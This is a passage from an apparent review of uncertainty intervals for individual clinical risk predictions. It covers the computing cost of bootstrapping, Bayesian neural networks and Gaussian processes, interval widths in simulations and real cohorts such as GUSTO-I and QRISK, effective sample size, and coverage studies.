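| Logistic regression with the covariance formula | One fit | One short formula | Weights and the matrix V |
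| Bootstrapping | B fits, times tuning and imputation | B predictions | All B models |
| Deep ensemble | K trainings | K passes | K networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training | S passes | One network |
| Variational Bayesian network | One training | S passes | A mean and a standard deviation for each Bayesian weight |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Many times one training | S passes | S sets of weights |
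| Exact Gaussian process | Time n³, memory n² | Time n for the mean, n² for the variance | All n patients' predictors and an n × n matrix |
| Sparse Gaussian process | Time nM² + M³, memory nM + M² | Time M² | M inducing points and an M × M matrix |

### Refitting a model hundreds of times

A logistic regression with a handful of predictors takes a fraction of a second to fit, so the 10,000 bootstrap models that Riley and colleagues made from the GUSTO-I data are easy to compute. They warn that bootstrapping becomes computationally heavy with big datasets, deep learning or *multiple imputation*, in which software fills in each missing value several times with different plausible values and the developer fits the model to each completed dataset.

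Combining bootstrapping with imputation and tuning multiplies the number of model fits. Suppose a developer wants 200 bootstrap models, creates ten imputed datasets from each bootstrap sample, and tunes each model by trying 20 settings in ten-fold cross-validation. Each tuned model takes 20 × 10 + 1 = 201 fits, including a final fit with the chosen setting, so the whole analysis takes 200 × 10 × 201 = 402,000. One processor would finish in 67 minutes if each fit took a hundredth of a second, but would need 279 days if each took a minute. Bootstrap samples don't depend on each other, so 100 processors could finish the slower analysis in under three days.

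Published analyses reach this scale. In the worked example in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, three of the 11 predictors have missing values, and the software repeats the imputation in each of 500 bootstrap samples. *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration* concerns stroke patients who get worse after doctors remove a clot. Its developers repeated the imputation, scaling and fitting in 1,000 bootstrap samples. To get confidence intervals for the models' overall performance, they then drew 100 samples from each of 1,000 other bootstrap samples, requiring about 100,000 fits for each of the two models they compared.

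Developers can cut the work in several ways, each with a drawback. *A Risk Prediction Tool for Invasive Melanoma* drew all 1,000 bootstrap samples from one of its imputed datasets. This leaves out the uncertainty about the missing values, because every model is fitted to the same guesses as if they were measurements. Du and colleagues began training each bootstrap model from the previous model's weights, a "warm start" that needed about a tenth as many training steps. This is valid only because their simplified network has a single best solution. An ordinary network would settle near the previous model's weights, which depend on patients who may not be in the new sample. Penalised logistic regression can also use warm starts, but the fits then have to run one after another, at least within each processor.

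The cheapest option is the covariance formula for ordinary logistic regression, which needs no refitting and can even predict the intervals before a study begins. If I is the average information that one patient contributes about the weights, the standard error of a patient's log-odds is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{x^{\top} I^{-1} x}{n}},$$

so four times as many patients halve it. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes software that uses this idea. In one example the model has three yes/no predictors, so there are only eight kinds of patient. The developer enters an overall risk of 0.059, assumed weights and a planned sample of 453, and the software calculates the interval that each kind of patient should expect.

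### The Gaussian process and its matrix

The time an exact Gaussian process needs to invert its matrix grows with the cube of n. Its memory use grows with the square of n, according to *GpFlash* (2026), which presents a faster library for such models. The figures below assume eight bytes per number, n³/3 operations per inversion and a computer that performs 100 billion operations a second.

| Patients | Memory, exact | Time for one inversion | Memory, 40 inducing points |
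|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 MB | under a millisecond | 0.2 MB |
| 40,830 (GUSTO-I) | 13 GB | 4 minutes | 13 MB |
| 788,880 (heart failure) | 5 TB | 19 days | 250 MB |

With a yes/no outcome, fitting a Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation takes several matrix inversions for each setting of the hyperparameters. At five inversions for each of 50 settings, fitting the GUSTO-I data would take about 16 hours.

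The last column uses the 40 inducing points that Li and colleagues chose for all three of their prediction tasks, the largest of which had 1,453,012 patients. Using so few points cuts the time for the matrix work from about n³ to nM², a factor of several hundred million for their heart failure data. They also used KISS-GP, a version that places the inducing points on a regular grid so that time and storage grow only in proportion to n. The saving depends on 40 points being enough, which is more plausible here because a neural network had already reduced each patient's history to 24 numbers.

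Exact methods have also become faster. In *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) put the usual limit for these methods at about 10,000 data points. They trained on over a million in less than two hours by splitting the matrix between several graphics processors (GPUs) and replacing the inversion with repeated multiplications. Their exact models predicted much better than the approximations they tested. *gp2Scale* (2025) describes a run on 10 million temperature readings, for which the full matrix would fill 800 TB. The method uses kernels that are exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so the computer can skip many of the entries. Even so, each iteration took 477 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, and a complete run would take about a week. The unfinished model was only slightly better than the best approximation, and a hospital seems unlikely to pay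 for that much computing.

### One network or many

In the intensive-care study by Dusenberry and colleagues, a Bayesian network needed far less storage than an ensemble. The network with Bayesian embeddings had 7.22 million parameters, which take up 29 MB at four bytes each. The ensemble's 200 networks had 6.16 million parameters each, or 1.23 billion in total, which take up 4.9 GB. A hospital can also choose how many draws to take from the Bayesian network for each prediction, whereas developers must fix an ensemble's size before training it.

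They conclude that the Bayesian network needs considerably less computation. This is true of training, but predicting with 200 draws still takes 200 passes through the network per patient, as many as the ensemble. Making only the output layer Bayesian would avoid most of this work, because the rest of the network could run once per patient. However, that version had the worst log loss of the Bayesian networks.

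In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used notes from about 323,000 hospital stays to predict deaths after discharge. A single model took 1.03 GPU hours, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes took 1.08, and an ensemble of five took 4.43. These times cover only small classifiers added to a language model that the team had already trained and kept fixed. An ensemble of classifiers leaves out the uncertainty in the language model's weights, but an ensemble of five complete language models would also multiply the larger computing time for the language model itself.

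Markov chain Monte Carlo takes longer than ordinary training. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), ordinary training on a set of small photographs took about half an hour, while a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler that uses small batches of data took about 4.5 hours. Developers who want a cold posterior also have to find the right temperature. Comparing a grid of nine temperatures with one chosen by a new method took 45.5 hours.

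Full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs far more computation than the other methods. Izmailov and colleagues ran it across 512 specialised processors. Each draw took 70,248 gradient calculations over 40,960 photographs, and they made 870 draws and kept 720. They also ran it on five small regression datasets, using only 100 draws and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, which is much closer in size to a typical clinical model.

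### Predicting for one patient

Which method takes less computing time depends on whether training or prediction takes up most of that time. *neuralGAM* (2025), which describes software for an interpretable type of neural network, compares Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble. If T is the time to train one model and P is the time for one pass, dropout with 150 passes takes T + 150P and an ensemble of ten models takes 10T + 10P. If T is one hour and P is one second, dropout takes 62.5 minutes and the ensemble takes just over ten hours. After training, however, dropout needs 15 times as many passes as the ensemble for each new prediction.

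Using fewer draws saves time but makes the interval itself noisy. For roughly normal draws, the relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}}.$$

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), an engineering study, gives this sampling error as about 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for an ensemble of five. With 200 draws it would be 5%. Five predictions are also too few to get a 95% interval by sorting them and cutting off 2.5% at each end, so the ensemble's developers have to assume a shape for the risk distribution. A Gaussian process has no such sampling error, because a formula gives the variance of the latent score directly.

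Making hundreds of predictions takes negligible time with a small model, but it becomes a problem for large networks and systems that must respond quickly. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) notes that an ensemble's storage, memory and computing needs grow in proportion to its size, which makes ensembles hard to use where clinical systems have strict limits on memory or response time. Lechuga López and colleagues say that ensembles of Bayesian networks are also limited in real-time use by the computation they require.

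### Which methods suit which datasets

With up to a few thousand patients and a modest number of predictors, every method in the first table is practical, including an exact Gaussian process and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small network. Most clinical datasets are in this range. Miller and Blume retrained their models 100 times on samples of 500 and 5,000 patients, but their largest network had only 34,381 weights, and they caution that repeated retraining may be too demanding for large models. Estimation uncertainty tends to be largest in small datasets, so the computation required is rarely a good reason to leave out the interval.

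With tens of thousands of patients, bootstrapping a regression is still easy. An exact Gaussian process for GUSTO-I would fit in the memory of a good workstation, but a sparse one would save hours of computing per fit. Ensembles and variational inference are still feasible for neural networks of moderate size.

With hundreds of thousands of patients and a large network, bootstrapping the whole model is usually impractical. The realistic choices are dropout, variational inference, a sparse Gaussian process on top of the network, or an ensemble of about five networks. Li and colleagues used 30 draws per patient on datasets of this size, and doubling that number did not materially change their predictions.

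### What the hospital has to receive

According to Riley and colleagues, a hospital that wants intervals from an existing model needs either all the bootstrap models, the variance-covariance matrix, or the development data with code to rerun the analysis. Most developers provide none of these. Of two calculators for head injuries, CRASH gives an interval and IMPACT does not.

The files needed to calculate uncertainty are usually small. For a logistic regression with eight predictors and an intercept, the covariance matrix of the weights, V, has 45 distinct numbers, which would fit in a small table in the paper. A thousand bootstrap versions of the model contain 9,000 weights. Two hundred copies of Miller and Blume's largest network would take up about 28 MB. The full covariance matrix for that network would have 1.2 billion entries, which is why developers who use the Laplace approximation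 often keep only the diagonal.

If a hospital finds that the model is poorly calibrated for its own patients and updates it, the bootstrap also has to be repeated, because the old bootstrap models no longer apply to the updated model. Riley and colleagues regard an update as similar to developing a new model, with its own bootstrap.

A hospital can compare predicted with observed risks in its own patients, and put a confidence interval around the calibration curve, without using any of the three methods. Riley and colleagues show this for a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.2, the interval for the actual risk was about 0.25 to 0.45, so the prediction fell outside it. Such an interval is useful, but it is the same for everyone with the same predicted risk.

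Releasing the development data raises a privacy problem, and an exact Gaussian process can't avoid it. To predict for a new patient, the hospital's computer has to compare that patient with every development patient, so the model's file must contain all their predictor values. With the Laplace approximation and a prior mean of zero, the mean of the new patient's latent score is

$$k_*^{\top}(y-\hat r),$$

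where y lists the development patients' outcomes and r̂ their fitted risks. The entries of y − r̂ are positive for patients who had the outcome and negative for the others. Anyone with the file could therefore read off who died, and removing names may not protect a patient with an unusual combination of age, diagnoses and test results. Wang, Xu and colleagues had to complete training in the protection of research subjects and accept a data use agreement before they could work with their hospital notes. Developers could hardly post an exact Gaussian process built on such records online.

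Inducing points, which act as artificial patients, remove most of this problem. Li and colleagues used 40 points in 24 dimensions, which is 960 numbers, and the distribution of the latent scores at those points adds fewer than 2,000. An inducing point could still be close to a real patient with rare values.

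## How wide are the intervals for real patients, and why?

In simulations by Miller and Blume, models developed on 500 patients gave a person with a mid-range risk an interval between 0.24 and 0.49 wide. With 5,000 patients, the width fell to between 0.08 and 0.15. These widths include only the uncertainty that comes from the limited development sample. When researchers also vary how they build the model and which hospital supplies the data, adding patients narrows the range much less.

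### One hundred versions of the same model

Miller and Blume gave each simulated patient five predictors, three that affected the outcome and two that were noise. Because they simulated the outcomes, they knew every patient's true risk. They trained each type of model 100 times, each time on a new sample drawn directly from the simulated population, and applied all 100 versions to the same 10,000 test patients.

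They used two measures. The *empirical prediction interval width* is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's 100 predictions. The *empirical decision flip rate* is the share of all pairs of versions that put the patient on opposite sides of a decision threshold. If a share q of the B versions put the patient above the threshold, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 2q(1-q)\,\frac{B}{B-1}.$$

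With 100 versions, the flip rate is at most 0.505, which occurs when they split evenly. A flip rate of 0.40 means that 27 versions disagree with the other 73.

The models were almost equally accurate on the whole population, at 72.4% to 73.8% with 500 training patients and about 74.1% with 5,000. The table gives the average interval widths for test patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5. For the last two columns, Miller and Blume kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed.

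| Model (number of weights) | New data, 500 patients | New data, 5,000 patients | New seed only, 500 | New seed only, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solver (6) | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent (6) | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms (21) | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer (281) | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.069 |
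| Network with two hidden layers (33,841) | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.093 |

The two-layer network's interval is 0.49 wide, about as wide as the interval from 0.08 to 0.58 that Riley and colleagues obtained from 500 real heart-attack patients.

In theory, interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many patients should divide it by 3.16. In four of the five models, the width fell by a factor of 3.0 to 3.2. If widths kept shrinking at this rate, reaching a width of 0.04 would take about 20,000 patients for the plain regression and about 74,000 for the two-layer network.

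More flexible models give wider intervals, but the number of weights is a poor guide to flexibility. The regression with polynomial terms has 21 weights, and its intervals were as wide as those of a network with 281 weights. The comparison also favours the plain regression, because Miller and Blume generated the outcomes from a logistic regression.

The flip rate depends on how close a patient's risk is to the decision threshold, as well as on the interval width. The threshold in the simulation was about 0.53. With 500 training patients and a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the flip rate was 0.30 for the plain regression and 0.40 for the two-layer network. This gap is much smaller than the one between their interval widths, because near the threshold even small changes in a prediction can change the decision. For patients with a true risk between 0.1 and 0.2, the network's intervals were still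 0.32 wide, but only 0.2% of pairs disagreed.

Miller and Blume found the same pattern in GUSTO-I, using a decision threshold of 0.07. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, and they varied most for high-risk patients. Most of that variation could not change a decision, because those patients' predicted risks stayed well above 0.07 in nearly every version of the model.

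### How much of the width comes from the seed

In Miller and Blume's results for 500 patients, changing only the seed gave both networks intervals between 10% and 28% as wide as those from resampling the whole training set. The figure was 28% for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5. With 5,000 patients, the range rose to between 54% and 65%. Miller and Blume describe the two sources of variation as comparable, but this nearly holds only for the logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent to 5,000 patients, where the widths were 0.105 and 0.114.

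The seed's share rises because adding patients reduces resampling variation faster than seed variation. With ten times as many patients, the networks' resampling widths fell by about two thirds, but their seed-only widths fell by only about a third. This fits Jain and Bates's finding that the seed mattered far more than resampling on 50,000 images. The seed therefore deserves most attention in large datasets, such as the intensive-care records on which 200 networks' predictions for one patient differed by up to 57.5 percentage points.

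Seed variation in logistic regression arises because stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches, stops somewhere near the best ones. An exact solver avoids this variation entirely by finding the same weights every time. Neural networks have no such solver, but averaging several networks reduces the variation.

### The width as a number of similar patients

A width of 0.26 means little to most patients. *Effective sample size* expresses the same uncertainty as a number of people. Suppose N\* people share a patient's predictor values and true risk r. The proportion of them who have the outcome varies from sample to sample with variance r(1−r)/N\*. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's predicted risk r̂ and solving gives

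$$N^* = \frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}.$$

For the 54-year-old with a head injury, 0.242/0.0031 gives the earlier figure of just under 80. The same calculation works for Miller and Blume's widths if each is treated as 3.92 standard deviations. With 500 training patients and a true risk of 0.45, the plain regression's prediction is as precise as an estimate from about 56 similar patients, and the two-layer network's is as precise as one from about 16. With 5,000 training patients, the figures are about 580 and 160.

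For a logistic regression, a standard approximation turns the formula into

$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}^2\,\hat r(1-\hat r)},$$

where SE is the standard error of the patient's log-odds. In the invented age model from the discussion of bootstrapping, the 60-year-old had an SE of 0.14 and a risk of 0.12, which gives an effective sample size of about 480. The 90-year-old had an SE of 0.33 and a risk of 0.38, which gives about 39. Both predictions come from the same model and the same data.

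The approximation also explains why models with more weights give wider intervals. If a regression has p weights and n development patients, the values of 1/N\* for those patients add up to p, so their harmonic mean effective sample size is n/p. With 500 patients, this is 83 for six weights and 24 for 21 weights. Adding weights usually reduces the effective sample size most for patients with rare characteristics.

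In their first paper on the measure, Thomassen and colleagues illustrated this with 1,214 GUSTO-I patients, of whom only 28 arrived in shock. A logistic regression on age and shock gave those 28 patients effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. Leaving shock out of the model made their effective sample sizes far larger but presumably made their predictions worse, since shock strongly predicts death. A large effective sample size therefore means that a prediction is precise, but it shows that the prediction is accurate only if the model is right.

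The formula for logistic regression does not cover machine learning models. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) estimate the variance in the general formula by bootstrapping. They tested two kinds of bootstrap in simulations with 2,812 patients and 900 deaths. Ordinary resampling gave effective sample sizes that were much too large for random forests and too small for neural networks. A *parametric* bootstrap, which keeps the same patients and draws new outcomes for them from the fitted risks, gave effective sample sizes closer to the true values for all five model types.

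They then fitted the five models to data from 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I, using the same 15 candidate predictors and 200 parametric bootstrap models for each of the five. An elastic net is a logistic regression that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Model | Smallest effective sample size | Median | Largest |
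|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
| Random forest | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had C statistics of 0.82 or 0.83. But for a patient with a risk of 0.07, the median effective sample sizes imply a standard deviation of 0.005 for the logistic regression, 0.018 for the neural network and 0.13 for the random forest. Thomassen and colleagues used the software's default settings to save time, and the random forest might have done better with others. Riley and Collins had found that limiting the depth of the trees made a forest's predictions much more stable.

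The largest value, 63,125, exceeds the number of patients in the data, which happens only when the predicted risk is extremely low. A patient with a risk of 0.001 and an SE of 0.15 has an effective sample size of about 44,500, because the denominator contains r̂(1−r̂), which is almost zero. The predicted risk then has very little uncertainty, but only on the assumption that the trend in the data continues to that patient's unusual predictor values.

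### 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

All the widths so far come from one modelling procedure applied to samples from one population. Barreñada and colleagues measured what happens when the procedure and the population also change. Their models estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer a woman to a specialist surgeon. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven, Belgium, as a fixed test set.

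Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors, including age, the size of the tumour and the blood level of a protein called CA125. They then varied three things:

- **The modelling.** There were 33 versions, with different treatments of continuous predictors, different penalties and rules for dropping predictors, and random forests or XGBoost in place of regression.
- **The data.** There were six versions, with different definitions of tumour size and of the share of solid tissue, and different ways of handling missing values.
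- **The population.** The training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

This makes 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 combinations. Barreñada and colleagues trained each one once on each of 100 random samples, giving 59,400 models for each of three sample sizes. They drew the larger samples from synthetic patients generated to resemble the real ones.

For each test patient, they calculated the range containing the middle 95% of the predicted risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether the risk was at least 0.1, a common threshold for this decision. The table gives averages over the 100 patients. "Estimation only" refers to 100 models that differed only in their training sample.

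| Patients per training sample | Range, estimation only | Range, all sources | Models in the minority, estimation only | Models in the minority, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

The estimation-only ranges shrink with the square root of the sample size, as in Miller and Blume's simulation, while the other ranges change little. If ranges behave like standard deviations and the sources of uncertainty are independent, subtracting the square of the estimation-only range from the square of the other range gives the square of the part that estimation does not explain. That part is √(0.46² − 0.22²) = 0.40 at 400 patients, 0.40 at 2,000 and 0.39 at 10,000. By 10,000 patients, estimation uncertainty contributes about 1% of the total variance.

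For one patient, predictions from models trained on 10,000 people covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so this usual measure of performance would not have revealed the variation.

The figure of 0.39 gives equal weight to 594 combinations that the researchers chose, some of which produced poor models, so it is not the width of a proper 95% interval. The worst model trained on 10,000 patients scored −1.5 on a measure of clinical usefulness where zero or below means no benefit. A developer who tested that model would have discarded it. Other features of the study instead make the range too small. Every model used the same six predictors, although choosing predictors is one of a developer's main decisions, and the records limited how far the measurements could vary.

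### Why the three methods leave this out

Let s stand for one combination of modelling choices, measurements and population. The variance of a patient's predicted risk over everything that could have been different is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = E_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r\mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(E[\hat r\mid s]\big).$$

The first term is estimation uncertainty, averaged over the combinations. The second is the disagreement between combinations that would remain with unlimited data.

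Bootstrapping, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes each estimate Var(r̂ | s) for the one combination the developer chose. Bootstrapping repeats one procedure on one set of patients, and the two Bayesian methods take the network or the kernel as given. With more data, all three give narrower intervals around the answer that combination leads to. On the ovarian data, bootstrapping the preferred model with 10,000 patients would give intervals about 0.04 wide on average, while the 59,400 models typically differed by ten times as much.

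Developers can add part of the second term by having each bootstrap run pick at random from a list of reasonable procedures or, in a Bayesian analysis, by putting a prior over several networks or kernels and averaging their predictions. The interval would then depend on the list, which would differ between teams.

Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, illustrates how much analysts' choices can differ with an experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to estimate whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams adjusted for 21 different sets of variables, and their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The experiment concerned an association, not individual predictions, but prediction models involve the same kind of choices.

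Applicability uncertainty is harder to add because it requires data from other places. Steyerberg, who also worked on the ovarian study, concludes that a large sample avoids only a small part of the problem and that nobody can quantify the uncertainty completely.

### Heart disease risk in English primary care

Large samples don't prevent the problem in practice either. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of 3.86 million people at 392 general practices in England. They built a series of models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, starting with the predictors in QRISK2, the version of QRISK that doctors used at the time. They compared the models' predictions for 200,000 people they had held back. Guidelines recommended considering a statin at a risk of 10%, so the uncertainty matters most for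 people just below that level. The table covers people to whom model A gave a risk of 9% to 10%. The first row gives model A's average confidence interval, and each of the other rows gives the range that contains 95% of these people's risks under a later model.

| Model | What it adds | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | QRISK2 predictors (confidence interval) | 9.1–9.9% | 9.2–9.8% |
| B | QRISK3 predictors | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
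| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, a thickened heart wall, frequent medical records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| D | Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| F | Plausible random values, instead of averages, for missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

For women, the last range is about 15 times as wide as the confidence interval. Harrell's C, a version of the C statistic for outcomes that develop over time, stayed at 0.86 or 0.87 for women and 0.84 or 0.85 for men.

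The ovarian ranges show the spread of predictions for one person, whereas these show the spread of new predictions among many people who had nearly the same prediction from model A. Part of this spread is not uncertainty, because extra predictors put each person in a narrower group, as the CT findings do in the CRASH calculator, so the old and new risks can both be correct.

Calendar year had the largest effect. The rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, so someone assessed in 2015 had about half the risk of a person with the same predictors in 1998. Model A pools all those years, so it overestimates the risk of recent patients, and its confidence interval is narrow because the sample is very large. Pate and colleagues checked whether wider use of statins explained the decline, and found that the rate fell faster, by about 6% a year, among people already taking them. They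 estimated that model A puts 6.65 million people in England above 10% risk, and that model F would move 3.79 million of them below 10%.

*Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found that individual QRISK3 predictions changed substantially when the model allowed for variation between general practices. Applicability uncertainty therefore exists even within a single country and health service.

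### Five techniques for suspected blood clots

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, compared five techniques on the same data and predictors. Of the 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, 1,146 (19%) had a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs. They predicted the clot from six predictors using ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates patients with and without the clot. The AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, but they measured them on the same patients they had used to develop the models, which overstates the performance of flexible models.

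Doctors commonly investigate further when the risk of a clot is at least 0.02. For one patient, the random forest gave a risk of 0.00, ordinary logistic regression 0.011, the neural network 0.012, ridge regression 0.028 and the support vector machine 0.10, so whether that patient reached the threshold depended only on the technique. For another patient, logistic regression gave 0.36, the neural network 0.37 and the random forest 0.03.

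Much of this disagreement comes from poor calibration, which a developer can detect and correct. The forest's "risk" was the share of its 1,000 trees that voted for a clot. If a patient's true risk is 0.10, nearly every tree may vote against a clot, which puts the share close to zero. Yusufujiang and colleagues found clear miscalibration in the forest and the support vector machine. The two well-calibrated models, logistic regression and the neural network, nearly agreed on both patients. Ridge regression was slightly off because its penalty pulls every risk towards the average of 19%, and it gave no patient a risk below 0.02.

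One set of their results is hard to reconcile with the rest. They report that at the 0.02 threshold, the neural network missed 18% of the clots, and 5% of the patients it classed as negative had a clot. If the network were well calibrated, fewer than 2% of the patients it gave a risk below 0.02 should have one. Either the network's lowest predicted risks were much too low, or those figures come from a higher threshold.

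Yusufujiang and colleagues also quote a larger comparison, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), which covered 3.6 million people at 391 English practices. For people with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, a random forest predicted risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and a neural network predicted risks between 2.4% and 7.2%. According to the University of Manchester's *Revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients*, machine learning models would put 57.8% of the 223,815 people with a QRISK risk above 7.5% below that level. It attributes this mainly to *censoring*, which occurs when people leave their practice before the ten years are up. Many machine learning algorithms do not allow for this. An algorithm that counts those people as healthy will predict risks that are too low, and a bootstrap interval around its predictions would be too low as well.

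## Do the intervals contain the true value as often as they claim?

Researchers can check how often 95% risk intervals contain the true value only in simulations, where a formula sets each patient's risk in advance. With real patients, they can measure an interval's width but not its coverage, because nobody observes a patient's true risk.

Real data allow two weaker checks. If the outcome is a quantity, such as blood glucose, researchers can count how often outcome intervals contain the measured value. If the outcome is yes or no, they can check calibration in groups. In the breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, the actual risk among patients with a predicted risk of 0.8 was between 0.78 and 1.00. This suggests the prediction is about right for the group, but not that each patient's interval contains that patient's own risk.

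### A simulation with known risks

Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, tested how often 90% risk intervals contained the true probability. They simulated cases with two predictors, using a formula that gave each case a known probability of belonging to each of two classes. They drew 100 datasets and fitted six methods to each. The neural networks had two layers of ten units. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

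| Method | Coverage (target 0.90) | Average width | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian network, variational inference | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The deep ensemble and the Markov chain Monte Carlo network had the same calibration error, but more than half of the ensemble's intervals did not contain the true probability. They left out the uncertainty from a limited sample. Bootstrapping took no more computing than the ensemble and raised coverage from 0.48 to 0.84.

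Variational inference gave the widest intervals and still missed 41% of the true probabilities, so many of them were in the wrong place. Ries and colleagues caution that Bayesian neural networks are hard to fit and that other software might have done better. The Gaussian process was conservative, with intervals about 60% wider than those from Markov chain Monte Carlo.

These results come from one artificial population with two predictors, and the ranking could change with 20. The coverage figures are also averages over all cases, so an average of 0.91 could combine 0.97 for typical cases with 0.60 for unusual ones. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) avoids this averaging by simulating 100 new datasets and counting coverage separately at each combination of predictor values. Its method adds a form of bootstrapping to a deep ensemble. The confidence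 intervals were wider than an ordinary ensemble's and scored better for coverage on seven of eight datasets.

### Penalised models and high-risk patients

Only one of the simulations started from clinical data. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, used the records of 128 men with penile cancer, 25 of whom died within five years. They fitted a ridge regression with nine predictors and treated it as the truth, which gave every man a known risk. They then simulated 1,000 development datasets with about 45 deaths each, fitted several models to each dataset, and checked the 90% intervals for the original 128 men.

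Ordinary logistic regression had poor coverage. Penalised models generally did better, but their errors depended on the patient's risk. Ridge intervals contained the true risk slightly too often for low-risk men and not often enough for men in roughly the top 15% of risk. Lasso intervals also contained it too often for low-risk men. Two Bayesian models had slightly too little coverage for men at both extremes of risk and slightly too much for those in between. All the methods did better with more deaths per predictor. Choudhury and Das similarly found that the coverage of 90% intervals for the weights of a lasso logistic regression approached 90% as the sample grew.

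A small calculation shows why extreme patients suffer. Suppose a patient's log-odds differ from the average by θ, the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data give an estimate of θ with a standard error of 1. The posterior mean is half the estimate and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71, so the 95% credible interval is half the estimate plus or minus 1.39. Over many repeated datasets, its coverage depends on the true θ:

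| True θ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |

If patients' values of θ follow the prior, coverage averages exactly 95%. But the prior pulls every estimate towards the average, so patients with a θ of 3, for whom a warning matters most, usually get intervals that are too low.

Pavlou and colleagues generated their outcomes from a logistic regression, so every model they tested had the right form. With real data, the model's form may be wrong, and coverage would probably be worse.

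### A bootstrap with too much coverage

Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, found that bootstrapped networks can also give intervals that are too wide. Their networks predict a survival curve, a patient's probability of still being alive at each point in time. They simulated between 1,000 and 10,000 patients under five formulas and counted how often a band around the predicted curve contained the whole true curve. The usual bootstrap's bands contained it far more often than intended under all five formulas.

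The excess comes from counting the randomness of training twice. Let v₁ be the variance in a prediction due to the sample of patients, and v₂ the variance due to random starting weights and batches, and assume that the two are independent. One network's prediction then has variance v₁ + v₂. The usual bootstrap measures how far each bootstrap network's prediction is from that of one original network. Both networks contain training randomness, so the measured variance is

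$$v_1 + 2v_2.$$

If the two standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.06, the original network's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.10, but the bootstrap estimates it as 0.117. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true risk about 98% of the time.

Ben Arie and Gorfine remove the extra v₂ by training 100 networks on the original data and measuring distances from their average. This brought coverage reasonably close to the target and narrowed the bands, but required 100 trainings in addition to the 200 for the bootstrap.

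The correction assumes that the networks are right on average. Ben Arie and Gorfine rejected one popular survival network because it was often substantially biased, and they needed deeper networks for the more complicated formulas. Bias lowers coverage, which may be why the bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than claimed in the simulation by Ries and colleagues.

### Measured outcomes in real data

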